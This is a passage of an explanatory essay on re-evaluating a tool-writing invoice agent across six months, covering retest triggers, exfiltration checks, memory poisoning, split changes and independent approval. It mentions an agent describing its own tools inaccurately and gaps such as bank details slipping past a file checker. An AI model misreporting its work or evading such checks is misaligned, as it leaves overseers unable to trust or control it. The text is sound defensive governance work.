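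While evaluators work, the company can keep a proposed change out of the live agent, roll back one already made, or pause the agent. A pause makes sense when the possible harm is serious and nobody knows the cause. If the agent continues with fewer permissions, the restriction has to block the specific way the agent could cause harm. Srivastava points out that limiting an agent to a small share of its work only limits the scale of the harm. For example, an invoice agent that handles 5% of the invoices can still leak the whole ledger.

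### The invoice agent from January to June

Suppose the company had followed this procedure from the start, with the change plan and indicators described earlier.

| Month | What happens | First criterion met | What the company retests | The agent meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Evaluators test the agent | None | Nothing | Works with its ten tools |
| February | The agent writes tool 7 (summaries) | An assumption fails | Rejection of forgeries when the agent reads summaries | Works without tool 7 |
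| March | Staff request a website account for tool 18 | Outside the approved range | Whether anything except order confirmations can leave | Works without the account |
| April | Staff request ledger access for tool 23 | Outside the approved range | Whether ledger data can reach the website | Works without ledger access |
| May | The agent starts using tool 31 (batches) | An assumption fails | Whether reviewers catch forgeries in batches | Goes back to single payments |
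| Early June | Staff ask to check the agent less often | The total passes a limit | How soon staff notice a planted fault | Keeps the shorter interval |
| Late June | The agent accepts 5 of 50 test forgeries | An indicator crosses its limit | Rejection of forgeries, with and without the stored tools and memories | Pauses |

In February, tool 7 is within the approved range and passes the acceptance test. But the January evidence depends on the agent reading each invoice in full. Evaluators therefore write new forgeries in which the only clue is a detail that a summary might leave out. Until they finish, the tool stays in a staging library, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for new skills.

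Suppose the agent accepts 8 of 300 new forgeries, or 2.7%. The company can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below the 5% it allows, and it releases the tool. If the agent accepted 10, the observed rate would be 3.3%, but the upper confidence limit would be above 5%. Under Srivastava's rules, the claim would remain unresolved, and the company could not treat the tool as safe.

The March criterion applies when staff request the website account, before the agent can use tool 18. The company decides that only order confirmations may leave, so it has to rewrite the safety claim. It places a program between the agent and the website to check every file. Evaluators try to get other files past the program, and the agent receives the account only after it has stopped every attempt.

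In April, the closure calculation shows that a request for read access to the ledger is serious, because the agent could then both read ledger data and send it out. The March tests didn't involve ledger data, and evaluators now find that the checking program misses bank details copied into the comments field of a genuine order confirmation. The company moves the ledger work to a separate sandbox, and staff export the monthly report by hand until the sandbox is ready. If the January plan had allowed new read access, the forbidden combination would have been the first criterion met.

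Tool 31 gets further because it needs no new permission. The plan forbids changes to how payments reach a reviewer, but the company's automatic check covers only permissions. The next day, the payment log shows fifty payments approved with one click, which contradicts the January assumption. At 2,000 invoices a month, roughly two batches go through in a day, so staff have to review about a hundred payments again. If they read the log only once a week, they would have to review more than 400. Reviewers then miss more forgeries in batches than among single payments, so the company leaves the tool off.

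In early June, staff want to lengthen the interval between their checks by 25%, as they did once in the spring. Each increase is small, but the two together would take the interval from 2 hours to about 3.1 hours, which is over the limit.

The late June alarm has no obvious cause, so the company pauses the agent and staff process invoices by hand. If the agent rejects 97% of forgeries with an empty store but only 90% with its June store, the problem is in the store, and the company restores the last saved copy that passed the test. Staff must also look for skills the agent derived from the faulty memories, and repeat the test after the agent has started learning again.

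Every claim is tested again before its previous result expires at six months. The company also avoids a full re-evaluation. If it had waited until June to look at the agent, four of the five January results in the earlier impact analysis would have needed new work, and the ledger could have left at any time since April.

### Four objections

Constant retesting could remove the benefit of letting an agent learn. In the example, people carry out six partial re-evaluations while the agent writes forty tools, and most tools need only automatic tests. But testing still causes delays, and some tools aren't worth them. In the Microsoft experiment, kept tools did not detectably improve average scores, whereas Yang and colleagues found a clear improvement. A company can reasonably discard a tool that saves less than its evaluation costs.

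The objection is harder to answer for memories, which change every day. The procedure checks most of them only through indicators and periodic tests, so there is some risk that a single bad memory will do harm before anyone notices.

Someone who wants to avoid a review could also split a large change into small ones. This doesn't work if the company limits the total change, because it compares today's agent with the January copy. It could work if the company used only Srivastava's table, where patches to a merely relevant component have no effect, however many there are. Srivastava acknowledges this gap and tells organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes.

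A company could also divide a dangerous combination between two agents, perhaps without meaning to. If one agent can read the ledger, the other can post files, and both use the same folder, the company has to run the closure calculation for the two agents together.

Risk can also build up through how an agent selects its updates. Gong and colleagues imagine two proposed changes, with harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%. A rule that always picks the riskier one, perhaps because it completes more tasks, adds ten percentage points of risk compared with choosing at random. Chen and colleagues propose detecting such drift by giving the agent a fixed set of safety tests and comparing its decisions with those of the starting version. The comparison doesn't depend on how many updates separate the two versions, but someone still has to judge whether a difference is an improvement.

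Nobody can list all the assumptions behind a safety case. Dykstra accepts this and recommends a register of residual unknowns, which records what nobody has tested or explained and what should happen as a result. In January, the invoice company could have recorded that nobody had tested how people review batches. The first batch would then have matched an entry in the register, even if the company had never stated the assumption about single payments.

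Missing records should also count against the evidence. Under Srivastava's rules, a result with no recorded dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch. Indicators, expiry dates and limits on the total can also prompt a test, even if nobody knows which assumption has failed. Dykstra also suggests that auditors plant changes, such as an altered permission or a missing log, and time how long the company takes to notice. The results would give the company some idea of how much it is missing.

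The last objection is that the company itself decides whether a change is significant, and it gains from deciding that the change is "not significant". Numerical limits help because 3.1 hours is clearly over a 3-hour limit, but people still have to judge whether an assumption has failed. Gong and colleagues recommend that whoever can propose a lasting update should not have the authority to approve it. For serious harms, Srivastava also rules out relying only on evidence from the team that built or runs the system. The person who approves the system must be separate from those responsible for the evaluation and the business.

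The same concern applies to the agent, which may describe its own tools inaccurately. Under Zhang's proposal, evidence that the agent produces can influence its permissions below the user's ceiling but can never raise the ceiling.

A small company that can't pay for an outside opinion on every tool could have an outsider recheck a random sample. If the company misjudged 4 of its 40 tools and the outsider checked 10, the outsider would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one mistake. With only one misjudged tool, the chance would be 25%, so sampling is better at discouraging habitual leniency than at catching a single dangerous tool. Outside review is most important when others bear the loss. The company itself pays for a forged invoice, but a leaked ledger may also harm the suppliers whose bank details it contains.

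### Forbidding, clearing or freezing the tool store

A company could avoid much of this work by letting the agent write tools but deleting them after each task. The Microsoft results suggest that the agent would lose little when its tools only repackage ordinary code. It would lose much more in quantum dynamics, where Claude Opus 4.6 worked about eight times as fast when it already had its tools. The company would still need triggers for new models, new permissions and new kinds of fraud.

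Clearing the store at intervals preserves some of the benefit, but it restores the January agent only if the company also clears the memories, withdraws the new permissions and uses the same model. Deleting tool 18 achieves little if the website account stays open, because the agent can write another uploader. The agent may also become unsafe again soon after each clearing. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, much of the increase in successful attacks came early, so an agent that starts afresh every month might go through the same rise each time.

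A company can instead freeze the store between scheduled releases. The agent proposes tools as it works, and once a quarter the company evaluates them together and adds the good ones. If the company also freezes the agent's memories, the evidence continues to match both the tools and the memories until the next release. Evaluators can also look for dangerous combinations across the whole batch. But a useful tool waits about six weeks on average.

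For the invoice agent, freezing is probably the best choice because its work is repetitive. The agent in *TimeSage-EV* also did recurring work and wrote most of its skills early, so the invoice agent's later tools may add less. A research agent that needs the tools from one task to begin the next would lose far more by waiting, so the full procedure is more likely to be worth the effort.
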